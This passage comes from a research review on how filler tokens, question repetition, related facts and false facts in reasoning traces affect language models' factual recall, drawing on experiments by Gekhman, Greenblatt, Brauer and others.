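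Goyal and colleagues took a more general approach and ran one of the few early tests of filler on recall. They added a "pause" token to the vocabulary of a one-billion-parameter model and inserted it at random places in the training text, where it made up 10 percent of the tokens. They then fine-tuned the model on each test with 10 or 50 pauses between question and answer. Two of the tests, Natural Questions and Web Questions (a set of questions people commonly ask online), were closed-book. The table shows the percentage of exact matches with the better of the two pause lengths.

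| Where training included pauses | Natural Questions | Web Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 23.6 | 13.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 24.3 | 12.4 |
| Pretraining only | 24.3 | 15.0 |
| Both | 26.9 | 16.0 |

Pauses helped when the model had seen them throughout its training. The gain on Natural Questions is fairly convincing, since repeated fine-tuning runs varied by much less than the gain. On Web Questions, the runs varied by almost as much as the gain, and more than half of the gain appeared even when the model answered without pauses. Some of the Web Questions gain may therefore come from a change in what the model learned during pretraining rather than from extra computation when it answers.

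Adding ordinary periods did not improve the answers of a model that had not trained with pauses. Goyal and colleagues suggest that standard training teaches a model to be "quick" and leaves it unable to use a delay. A reasoning model's training, by contrast, rewards correct answers that come after hundreds or thousands of tokens, so the model could learn to use those positions for computation even when their text contributes little.

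### "Let me think" in place of the reasoning

Gekhman and colleagues tested this on recall with Gemini-2.5-Flash. They replaced each reasoning trace the model had written with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. The replacement text could not carry intermediate results, because the model did not choose the words. It also contained no facts and did not restate the question.

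The meaningless trace helped a great deal. These are the percentages of correct answers on a single attempt:

| Test | No reasoning | "Let me think." repeated | The model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 20.6 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7 | 55.4 | 56.9 |

The comparison is approximate because the last column omits a few questions that the other two include. The repeated sentence accounts for 62 to 85 percent of the single-attempt gain on SimpleQA Verified, and at least 75 percent, possibly all, of the gain on EntityQuestions. The exact shares depend on how many of the omitted questions the model would answer correctly with reasoning.

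Some of that gain might come from switching reasoning on, whatever the length of the trace. To check, Gekhman and colleagues ran a version in which "Let me think." appeared only once. The model was still in reasoning mode and had no useful text to read, but it did consistently worse than with the full-length version. They take the difference as strong evidence that the model uses the extra computation. The percentages above overstate what length contributes, since they include any benefit from a single "Let me think."

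Even with this control, the full-length version could do better partly because it resembles the conditions under which the model learned to answer well. When a reasoning model is trained, answers rarely follow a three-word trace, and when they do, the question was probably easy or the answer careless. A long trace is more typical of training, whatever its text.

More filler did not always help. When Gekhman and colleagues fixed the filler's length instead of matching it to the original trace, results on SimpleQA Verified improved, with small fluctuations, up to an input length of 2,048 tokens, then got steadily worse at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Additional useful computation should not make results worse, so long stretches of repetition probably do some harm, perhaps because they draw attention away from the question or look unlike anything in training. Goyal and colleagues also found a best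 length for each test. On a set of school mathematics problems, 10 pauses improved accuracy, but 50 returned it to about its starting level.

### The Pennington question

Gekhman and colleagues use the question about Mary Engle Pennington to illustrate the buffer effect. When Gemini-2.5-Flash reasoned before giving the correct year, 2018, its trace contained nothing that looks useful. The model restated the question and planned to search the web, although it had no search tool. It still answered 2018 when the researchers replaced this trace with "Let me think." repeated to a similar length, but it gave the wrong year when the phrase appeared only once.

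This fits the hypothesis, but it is a single question that the researchers chose for that reason. The model also sampled its answers at temperature 1, so any of them could differ on another attempt. If the model had a 50 percent chance of answering 2018 under each of the four conditions, it would produce this exact pattern of two right answers and two wrong ones about once in 16 tries. Researchers choosing from 2,000 questions would find many such cases. The averages over all the questions are much better evidence.

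### Where filler falls short

The repeated sentence comes close to real reasoning on a single attempt, but Gekhman and colleagues found no length of filler that matched the full benefit of reasoning as measured by Ω, which gives most of its weight to large numbers of attempts. Filler therefore seems to help more with answers the model already gives fairly often than with answers it almost never gives.

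A likely reason is that filler is the same on every attempt, so a correct answer that is very improbable after the repeated sentence stays about as improbable all 100 times. Real traces vary, and if one in 20 contains something that makes the answer nearly certain, at least one of 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed. This would also explain why, in another of their experiments, a short list of facts from the traces recovered most of the gain at large k.

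All of these recall results come from one model. Gekhman and colleagues did not repeat the filler experiments with Gemini-2.5-Pro or Qwen3-32B. Experiments on other tasks show that the effect of filler varies greatly between models.

### Filler and arithmetic in newer models

By the end of 2025, some models could use filler tokens to improve their answers without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer mathematics problems with no written working. Some prompts added the numbers from 1 to 100 or more after the problem, and others repeated the problem several times. On a set of mostly easy competition problems, adding the numbers from 1 to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45 to 51 percent, and stating the problem five times had the same effect. Rows of dots and Latin placeholder text worked about as well as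 the numbers.

The results for generated arithmetic problems show how much models differ. All figures are percentages correct.

| Model | Problem once | Problem, then counting to 100 | Problem ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 |
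| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |

The changes for GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 could be due to chance, as could the change for GPT-5.2 with counting. Gemini 3 Pro gained 15 points from repetition but lost more than 21 with filler, a drop far too large to be chance. Extra computation alone does not easily explain this difference, because both prompts give the model extra positions after the first statement of the problem. We would also have to assume that filler can do harm, and that the harm sometimes outweighs the benefit.

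Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found a similar spread. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write the filler, it wrote explicit reasoning in about 60 percent of its responses. Discarding those responses would skew the sample towards easy problems and make filler look more helpful than it is, so they supplied the filler and the word "Answer:" themselves. With this method, filler that counted to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 11.2 points on arithmetic and 10.0 points on four-digit multiplication.

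The position of the filler also mattered. On multiplication, repeating the word "pause" after the question raised accuracy by 8.9 points, while repeating it before the question raised it by only 1.6. This fits the computation account, since the model's computation at tokens before the question cannot use the question.

Arithmetic is a poor proxy for recall, though, because it requires intermediate results, and a network with more positions can compute several of them at once. Greenblatt acknowledges that his results are consistent with filler helping only with arithmetic.

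### Facts inside the filler

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) used questions that are closer to recall, combining stored facts with a small calculation. They tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, again with no written reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
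|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54 → 72 | Not reported |
| Two facts added together | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| A letter of a recalled name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | Values of invented variables, all given in the prompt | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

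Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on the first task by 18 points, even though it had not helped the model in Greenblatt's arithmetic test. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but numbers or letters in scrambled order gave scores about 10 points lower.

Because these models have public weights, Brauer and colleagues could examine what the network computes at the filler positions. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to a state from an earlier layer to show which words that state makes most likely. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers over a row of ten dots, the first number was easiest to read at the first few dots and the second at later ones. When the answer was correct, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. At one middle layer, the filler also reduced the share of the answer position's attention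 that went to the question, from almost 16 percent to between 3 and 4 percent. Another 13 to 18 percent went to the dots, which themselves attended to the question.

To test whether the model uses the numbers that can be read from its stored states, Brauer and colleagues also swapped states between questions. They made 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as two people's ages at death. They ran the model on both questions in each pair, then replaced the stored states at the 100 dots after one question with those from the other. Before the swap, the other question's answer ranked 96th among the possible next tokens. Afterwards it ranked 11th, and in 13 percent of pairs the model gave it as its answer.

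In the two-fact task with 50 dots, swapping only the 12 positions where the first atomic number was readable had 93 percent of the effect of swapping the whole row. Swapping the other 41 positions (the row included a few extra tokens) had much less effect. So the dots carry information about the particular question, and the answer depends on that information.

This is the best evidence that models can compute over meaningless text, but it does not show that filler helps them recall facts. For the task with one fact, Brauer and colleagues kept only facts that the model got right at least three times out of four when asked for the fact alone. This excluded the cases that matter here, in which a model has stored a fact but fails to produce it. DeepSeek V3 also gained most on the systems of equations, which involve no stored facts. When it failed to add two atomic numbers, both numbers were usually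 still readable in the filler and only the sum was missing. In these tasks, filler seems to help mainly with the step after recall.

The swaps also don't show where the model looked up the fact. The network could retrieve Mozart's age at the dots, or retrieve it while processing "Mozart" and copy it to the dots for the addition. Both would produce the same result, but only the first would support the idea that extra positions give the model more chances to find a fact.

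Brauer and colleagues cite a result by Greenblatt that involves more recall. Counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 percent on questions that chain three facts. But these questions require using the result of one look-up in the next, so this gain too could come from combining facts better rather than recalling them better.

### Gains without any work on the question

Baherwani and colleagues ran a test that separates computation about the question from other effects of filler. They gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems and blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the problem, so the filler could hold no information about which numbers to multiply. Accuracy was 57.3 percent without filler, 60.9 percent with ordinary filler and 60.7 percent with blocked filler, so blocking removed almost none of the gain.

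In this setting, filler must have helped in some other way. It changes the distance between the question and the answer, and it gives the answer position other tokens to attend to. Either change could improve the result. The gain was small, and the test covers only one model and one task. The finding is consistent with the swaps, which show that DeepSeek V3 stored question-specific information in the filler on other tasks. But it means that a gain from filler, including the gain from "Let me think.", does not prove that the model did extra computation about the question.

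The content of the filler can also affect accuracy in ways that extra computation cannot easily explain. Digits of pi and random numbers lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples, but raised it when the prompt had ten. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6 percent with no filler and close to zero after a list of animal names, because it stopped giving short answers and began to write at length. Baherwani and colleagues point out that some filler shifts the model into a different mode of behaviour.

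Such shifts may explain some reported gains on knowledge tests. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that adding spaces, periods, dashes or similar tokens raised scores on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the science test ARC, by up to 12.4 percentage points. The best token and the best number of tokens differed between models, and adding more than 64 severely hurt most models' performance. The largest gain among so many combinations will partly reflect luck. Small models also often fail multiple-choice questions because of the format, so changing it might raise their scores without improving their recall.

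### Repeating the question

Some researchers attribute the benefit of extra text to how a model processes its prompt. Each word can attend only to earlier words, so the network processes the first words of a question without information from the last ones. If the question appears twice, every word in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested repeating the whole prompt on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. With reasoning off, repetition significantly improved the score in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and never significantly lowered it. The gains were larger when a multiple-choice prompt listed the options before the question, as one would expect if word order is the problem. In an extreme case, the prompt gave a list of 50 people and then asked for the 25th.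 Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21 to 97 percent.

Leviathan and colleagues also padded the prompts with periods to the same length. This didn't improve results, so for those models and tests the benefit came from repeating the words, not from the extra positions alone. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made almost no difference, helping in 5 of 28 cases and hurting in one. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, because reasoning often begins by restating the question. Hao, Li and colleagues study that habit in reasoning models in *Echoes as Anchors*. They trained or prompted models to restate the question and found consistent gains on mathematics tests.

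Restating the question may therefore be one way real reasoning traces help, and the Pennington trace did restate it. This could plausibly help recall because the name "Mary Engle Pennington" comes after "What year was" but before the mention of the National Inventors Hall of Fame, so the network first processes the name without that context. When the name is repeated, the network could use the whole question to retrieve facts about her.

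There is little evidence that repetition helps recall, however. None of Leviathan and colleagues' tests requires a short answer from memory. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that repeating the question neither helped nor hurt on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and the reading test SQuAD. Questions of pure recall are usually one short sentence, so a model has less to gain from a second reading than it does with a list of 50 names.

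Rereading may also explain the "Let me think." result. The repeated sentence does not contain the question, so the model gets no second copy of it. But every filler position comes after the full question and can attend to all of it, so the network has many chances to process the question as a whole. Rereading in this sense is a form of extra computation, not a competing explanation. The more serious alternative explanation is that long filler puts the model into a state in which it answers better, without processing the question at those positions.

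Baherwani and colleagues' blocking test could separate these two explanations for recall. If preventing the repeated sentence from attending to the question eliminated the gain Gekhman and colleagues found, the model would have to be using those positions to work on the question. If the gain survived, the buffer hypothesis would be wrong about recall, even though meaningless text improves it. The test requires control over a model's attention, which is possible with Qwen3-32B because its weights are public. However, someone would first have to show that filler improves that model's recall.

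## Related facts in the reasoning as cues for the answer

Filler recovers much of the benefit of reasoning on a single attempt but less of it over many attempts, which suggests that the content of the reasoning matters too. Gekhman and colleagues read Gemini-2.5-Flash's traces and found mostly candidate answers, descriptions of searches the model could not run, and facts related to the question. Chains of logical steps were rare. They hypothesize that the related facts act as cues, an effect they call *factual priming*.

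Put formally, a fact f primes the correct answer a to a question q if

P(a | q, f) > P(a | q, n),

where n is meaningless text of the same length as f. Without n, any gain could come from the extra computation that the additional tokens allow.

### Spreading activation in human memory

The idea comes from psychology. People tend to recognise the word "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "bread". In 1975 Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus explained effects like this with a theory of *spreading activation*, which extended earlier work by Ross Quillian. In this theory, memory is a network of linked concepts. Thinking of one concept activates it, and the activation spreads along the links to related concepts, which become easier to retrieve as activation builds up in them. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) describes how researchers can simulate this process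 by activating one word in a network, letting the activation travel for a fixed number of steps, and measuring how much reaches a second word.

Cues do not always help people remember. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the *fan effect*, in which a concept's many associations compete during retrieval. It also describes experiments in which people who studied a list of words "remembered" a related word that was not on it. If language models behave similarly, a fact with many associations should be a weak cue, and some facts should bring up the wrong answer.

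The comparison with spreading activation is only an analogy. In the theory, activation builds up at a concept and then fades, whereas a fact that a language model has written stays in the text, and the model can attend to it at every later token. A sentence can also state a relation, such as that Mahendra was the ninth king of Nepal, while activation only makes a concept more or less available. Gekhman and colleagues took their hypothesis from the theory, but their experiment tests whether the facts help the model answer, not whether anything like activation spreads inside it.

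### Earlier methods that had models write facts first

Well before this experiment, researchers were improving models' answers by having them write down relevant facts first. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues introduced generated knowledge prompting for commonsense questions in 2021. A model writes statements relevant to a question, and those statements then go into the prompt for the answer. In 2022, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues applied a similar idea to closed-book questions with RECITE, which has a model write out a relevant passage from memory before it answers.

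*From Storage to Access* compares recitation with direct answers and ordinary reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests that mostly ask for single facts. The prompts included up to ten retrieved facts, none of which contained the answer, so the tests were not strictly closed-book.

| Model | Test | Direct answer | Recitation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 28.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 |
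| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 51.6 | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PopQA | 18.0 | 19.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Natural Questions | 30.8 | 35.3 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 50.9 | 58.5 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 19.6 | 21.5 | 22.3 |

Qwen2.5-7B reasoned only because a prompt told it to, and this slightly lowered its scores, while telling it to recite raised them by about 2 to 6 points. Qwen3-8B, which learned to reason in training, gained about as much from its usual reasoning as from recitation. This may be because a reasoning model recalls related facts without being told to, while an ordinary model needs the instruction.

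*From Storage to Access* also trains a model to write facts for an untrained copy of itself, which then answers the question. On questions that combine several facts, with no retrieved facts in the prompt, the trained model's facts raised the copy's accuracy to 30.0 percent, from 24.2 percent with facts written by an untrained model.

None of these results isolates priming, because the model may include the answer among the facts it writes. If it writes "*Plain Tales from the Hills* is a collection by Rudyard Kipling", it has already recalled the author and only needs to copy the name. A test of priming has to remove statements that contain the answer.

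### The fact-list experiment

Gekhman and colleagues did this with Gemini-2.5-Flash in four steps:

1. A larger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, extracted the facts from each trace. A fact had to be a complete statement that made sense alone, such as "The capital of Iceland is Reykjavik". Names, search plans and remarks about the question did not count.
2. Gemini-2.5-Flash removed facts that only repeated the question.
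3. Gemini-2.5-Pro removed statements that gave away the answer. It did this once for the correct answer and once for the answer the model had actually given, since the two could differ.
4. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered the question again using the remaining list. With reasoning on, the list replaced the original trace. With reasoning off, the list appeared in the prompt as additional context.

In each mode, the researchers also ran a control with meaningless text the same length as the list. They repeated "Let me think" with reasoning on and, with reasoning off, a sentence stating that the context contained no factual information.

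The model did considerably better with the facts than with the meaningless text, in both modes and on both tests. With reasoning off, the list of facts recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. With reasoning on, the model did better still with the list, and on EntityQuestions it matched full reasoning while using far fewer tokens. This last result is more impressive because the model had not learned to answer from traces that look like lists of facts.

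On EntityQuestions, long filler, which adds computation but no facts, comes close to full reasoning on a single attempt, and a short list of facts matches full reasoning. For many questions, either one seems to be enough, so adding the effects of facts and computation would count part of the gain twice.

The control also doesn't show that the facts must be related to the question to help, because it compares related facts only with meaningless text. True statements about another subject might also improve answers, perhaps by making the prompt look more like an encyclopedia. Swapping the lists of facts between questions would test this.

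Another result from the same traces fits the hypothesis. Gekhman and colleagues took the 100 reasoning attempts at each question and kept only those that stated at least one fact. Expected accuracy rose from 27.9 to 30.2 percent on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9 to 58.4 percent on EntityQuestions. Since they compared attempts at the same question, easy questions cannot account for the difference. But whatever makes an attempt go well may produce both the facts and the right answer, so this is weaker evidence than the fact-list experiment. (Whether the facts are true also matters, as false ones make a correct answer less likely.)

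### The tenth king of Nepal

Gekhman and colleagues illustrate priming with the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" Gemini-2.5-Flash answered "Jitari Malla" with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed the ten kings and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The filter then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. Given the rest of the list with reasoning off, the model still answered correctly, but given meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king, Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah.

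In their later article, Gekhman and colleagues compare the first nine kings to a "semantic warm-up". More specifically, the list may replace the question with an easier one. To answer directly, the model needs a link between Birendra and the number ten. After the list, it only needs to know who followed Mahendra, the ninth king. That is a different stored fact, and the model has to combine it with a count to answer the original question. This makes the example a short chain of inference, even though a single stored fact could have answered the question.

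The model may also reach Birendra's name without counting, by continuing a familiar list. Language models are trained to continue text, and many documents presumably list Nepal's kings in order, so the first nine names may closely resemble the text that came before Birendra's name in training. Shuffling the nine names and removing their numbers would help to separate these explanations. The shuffled names should still help if they work as a general warm-up about Nepal's royal family, but not if the model relies on counting or on continuing the list.

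The Nepal example is therefore a poor guide to why fact lists help on average. The questions that Gekhman and colleagues took from EntityQuestions are about which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a work and whom a person married. None of them is about a numbered item in a series, but the fact list still matched full reasoning on this test, so something other than counting must explain why it helped there.

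### Could the list give the answer away?

The filter was a language model following instructions, so it may have missed some statements that revealed the answer. It was also meant to keep facts that named the answer without linking it to the question. For example, if the question is who wrote a novel, a statement about another book by the same author would stay in the list. The model answering the question would then only have to pick the right name from it.

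To check this, Gekhman and colleagues tried a stricter filter with reasoning off, removing every fact that mentioned the answer or a more general or more specific version of it. The resulting list helped less than the original one but still did considerably better than meaningless text. Some of the original gain may therefore come from the answer's name appearing in the list, although the stricter filter also removes useful facts that happen to include the name. The remaining gain cannot come from copying the name, unless this filter missed some mentions too.

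The choice of facts could also carry information about the answer, because a model may settle on an answer early in its trace and then write facts that fit it. If its answer is already Birendra, it may describe his father's reign, which would point to Birendra even after the filter removes his name. The experiment would then show that the facts are enough to produce the answer again, but not that they produced it originally. Using facts from an outside source, chosen without reference to the model's answer, would avoid this problem.

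### Narrowing down the candidates

Related facts might help by ruling out wrong answers, without improving the model's retrieval of the right one. In Ma and Hewitt's Canberra example, the facts the model goes through leave few other candidates.

To see how this differs from a more specific cue, suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10, a close rival 0.30 and all other answers together 0.60.

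| Cue | Correct answer | Close rival | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Makes the correct answer and the rival five times as likely relative to the others | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Makes only the correct answer five times as likely relative to the others | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

The first cue narrows the set of candidate answers but makes the rival even more likely, so greedy decoding would still give a wrong answer. Yet the chance of at least one correct answer in ten samples rises from 65 to 88 percent. Gains at large k are weak evidence against narrowing, because a model that guesses among fewer candidates will also give the correct answer more often.

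Consistency is better evidence, because guessing within a shortlist would not make a model more consistently correct unless the shortlist had only one or two names. Calderon and colleagues found that most models trained to reason gave correct answers more consistently when they reasoned. But they tested whole reasoning traces, so the finding does not show what a list of facts would do alone. Applying their consistency measure to fact lists would be a useful next step.

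Narrowing the candidates and cueing the answer may not be sharply distinct. Chughtai and colleagues found that, for simple facts, the network adds up separate contributions to each candidate. If it does the same here, a written fact is one more contribution. It raises the score of every candidate that fits it, so it narrows the choice more when fewer candidates fit.

### Recreating the text in which the model learned the fact

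A related fact might also help because it appeared near the answer in the training text. The encoding test by Calderon and colleagues, which uses Wikipedia passages, relies on this effect. For example, the passage about the band Love and Money mentions Glasgow, 1985 and three other members before the missing bassist's name. But the passage supplies both related facts and familiar wording, so the test does not show which helps. A version that reworded and reordered the same facts could show this.

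There is good evidence that wording alone can affect whether a small model recalls a fact. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained a model with 410 million parameters on the capitals of fictional countries, always written as "The capital of X is Y." The model completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5 percent of the time but never gave the right answer after "- Capital of X:". In a related run with several kinds of facts, replacing the colon at the end of such a request with "is" raised accuracy on capitals from 0.2 to 81.4 percent.

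Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the network's state just before the answer. Replacing the state after the failing request with the state after "The capital of X is" raised accuracy from zero to 96.3 percent. The reverse swap cut accuracy on the successful request from 99.7 to 2.3 percent. A state from a question about a different country worked almost as well as one from the same country, and so did states from questions about currencies and populations. The useful part of the state therefore reflected the form of the request and had little to do with the particular fact.

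This suggests that a trace could help by turning the question into the kind of sentence an encyclopedia uses, such as "The tenth king of Nepal was". That can't explain the fact-list result with reasoning off, because the question came first in those prompts, the list second and a fixed set of instructions last. The words just before the answer were therefore the same for real facts and for meaningless text.

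Varied training also seems to reduce the wording problem. Jang and colleagues first trained a second model on other facts in five forms, then taught it the same capitals as plain statements. When prompted with "- Capital of X:", a form it had never seen, it answered correctly 97.7 percent of the time. Large commercial models have seen facts and questions in many forms, which may be why Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between two wordings of the same question.

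Another result from the small models bears on the missing control in the fact-list experiment. The forms that failed still failed with a 30-token passage about something else before the request, so in that setting, at least, extra text alone did not help.

### Checking a candidate against other facts

Models can often recognise a correct answer that they fail to produce. A model might therefore propose an answer in its reasoning, recall related facts and reject the answer if the facts contradict it. If asked to name the tenth king of Nepal, for example, it could propose Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, recall that he was the seventh and try again.

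In the fact-list experiment with reasoning off, the model reads the list and answers immediately, so it cannot write down a candidate answer, test it and replace it. Most of the pass@k gain remains without written checks at this stage, though the network could still compare candidates internally. Checks in the original reasoning trace may also have shaped the list, for example by leaving it with facts about rejected candidates.

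Checking may matter more on SimpleQA Verified, where the list does not fully match ordinary reasoning. But full traces also contain more tokens, search plans and restatements of the question, so the remaining gap could have several causes.

### Signs of cueing inside the network

If written facts act as cues, they should change what the network retrieves internally. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* tests something close to this with two-fact questions. It compares the activity of *knowledge neurons*, the MLP neurons that contribute most to recalling a fact, on these questions with their single-fact baseline.

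A chain of thought generally raised the activity of these neurons. In LLaMA2-7B, telling the model to think step by step raised activity for the first fact from 13 percent below baseline to 2 percent below, but activity for the second fact stayed about 8 percent below. In LLaMA3-8B, the same instruction raised activity to 11 percent above baseline for the first fact and 6 percent above for the second. With worked examples, activity for both facts was above baseline in all three models tested, though only by 1 to 2 percent in LLaMA2-7B.

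The activity seems to affect the answers. When the researchers amplified the neurons for both facts, the models corrected 31 to 38 percent of the questions they had got wrong without a chain of thought. Amplifying random neurons corrected 1 to 3 percent in two models but 18 percent in LLaMA2-7B, so about half of that model's improvement may have been unrelated to the facts.

This is only indirect evidence for priming. A chain of thought for a two-fact question often states the first fact, so the neurons may be active because the model is writing that fact, not because another fact cued it. Higher activity also does not guarantee a correct answer. When the prompt falsely stated that Jean Genet wrote *Middlemarch*, the neurons for the true author became more active. Mentioning a topic can evidently activate the neurons for a stored fact about it, even when the statement is false.

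Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) studied how one recalled item leads to the next. In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, they asked models with two to nine billion parameters to name as many animals as they could. Like people, the models named a cluster of related animals, such as sea animals, and then switched to another cluster. The researchers used the *Jacobian lens*, a tool that estimates which words a model's internal state makes it more likely to produce.

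An animal's activation rose before the model named it. Words for a whole category also became more active before the model switched to that category, such as "water" before water animals. The models were more likely to switch when few unnamed animals from the current category remained among the 25 most active words. Leckie and colleagues could also make a model switch to a chosen category by pushing its internal states in the corresponding direction, so these states can help cause a switch.

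This resembles spreading activation more closely than the neuron results do, since related words become active before they appear in the text. But any model that predicts words must build up its prediction of a word before writing it, so a rise in activation alone does not show that earlier animals cued later ones. Listing animals is also easy and has many right answers, unlike recalling a fact that the model has just failed to recall. Researchers could use the same lens to test priming on such a fact, by giving a model one related fact at a time and checking whether the correct answer becomes more active inside the network before the model can give it.

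## False facts, false confidence and the decision to answer

The facts a model writes as cues may be false, but the model still conditions on them. Most documents in the training data are internally consistent, so a model learns to give a higher probability to text that fits what came before. If it wrongly writes that a composer was born in Vienna, it becomes more likely to give his nationality as Austrian.

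### Errors that lead to further errors

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) described this effect in ChatGPT and GPT-4. They asked the models 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models almost always began with "Yes" or "No". ChatGPT was wrong 60 percent of the time and GPT-4 83 percent, and both then made false claims to support the wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685.

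When Zhang and colleagues put the false claims to the models in a new conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of them and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. The researchers suggest that the models had made the claims to stay consistent with their first word, not because they lacked knowledge. These rates may overstate how many of the claims the models could recognise as false, because the right reply was always "No" and a model that tended to say "No" would do well regardless.

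Telling the models to think step by step before answering kept them from committing to an answer too early and removed most of the errors. But in about 95 percent of GPT-4's remaining wrong responses, the reasoning contained a false claim of this kind.

Those questions mostly needed several steps. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for the same effect in long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the eight-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model was still more accurate overall. After a supported claim, the chance of an unsupported one was 74 percent in the smallest model and 29 percent in the larger one. These figures imply chances of about 80 and 50 percent, respectively, after an unsupported claim.

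Neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure matter, so difficulty may explain some of this pattern. Chakrabarti also ran an intervention, which is better evidence. A stronger model scored each possible next token, and where the two models diverged, the intervention made the weaker model less likely to pick tokens on which they disagreed unusually strongly or unusually little. Applying this only between a false claim and the next claim prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second errors. The intervention holds the average disagreement fixed, but some of the improvement may still come from the stronger model's knowledge.

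The model's own uncertainty is a poor warning of these later errors. It rose sharply at the start of a false claim but fell by half within one token, while the disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to fall by half.

### Checking every fact in the reasoning

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether false facts in a reasoning trace are associated with wrong answers to recall questions. They had Gemini-2.5-Flash use web search to check separately each fact they had extracted from its own 100 traces per question. They called a trace *clean* if all its facts were correct and *hallucinated* if at least one was false. They discarded traces that stated no facts or included facts the model could not confirm or refute.

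On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4 percent of clean traces led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4 percent of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent.

The labels are probably good but not perfect. The researchers told the checker to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence, so some obscure true facts may count as false. They inspected 20 labels by hand and agreed with all of them, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14 percent.

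Most of the gap could come from the questions themselves, since a model that knows little about a subject will state more false facts about it and get more answers wrong. Suppose an easy question has 90 clean traces and 10 hallucinated ones, and the model is right 80 percent of the time after either kind. A hard question has 10 clean traces and 90 hallucinated ones, and the model is right 10 percent of the time after either. Pooling the two questions gives 73 percent correct after clean traces and 17 percent after hallucinated ones, even though the false facts did no harm.

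Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They used questions with at least 10 traces of each kind and left out those that the model always got right or always got wrong. For each question, they plotted the share of correct answers after hallucinated traces against the share after clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the fitted line should have a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the lines pass close to the origin, a question that the model gets right half the time after clean traces would drop to about 42 or 43 percent after hallucinated ones, which is a much smaller difference than the gap in the pooled figures.

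Even these slopes may exaggerate the harm, because sampling noise in the clean shares flattens a fitted line. If false facts had no effect and the true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, an ordinary fitted line would have a slope of about 0.83 with 10 clean traces per question and about 0.96 with 50, instead of 1. The average difference between the two shares would be a safer measure, because noise does not bias it.

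The comparison is also only a correlation. A trace that drifts towards the wrong person early on may produce both false facts and a wrong answer, without the facts causing the answer. A model may also settle on a wrong answer and then write facts to fit it. And a trace that states more facts has more chances to include a false one. If each fact has a 10 percent chance of being false, 73 percent of traces with three facts will contain no false facts, but only 35 percent of traces with ten will. Ma and Hewitt found longer traces before wrong answers, which suggests that models may write more when a question is hard for them.

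Researchers could settle this by changing one fact in a list from true to false and having the model answer again. Gekhman and colleagues already replaced reasoning traces with lists of facts to test priming, so the same set-up would work.

### Choosing traces with correct facts

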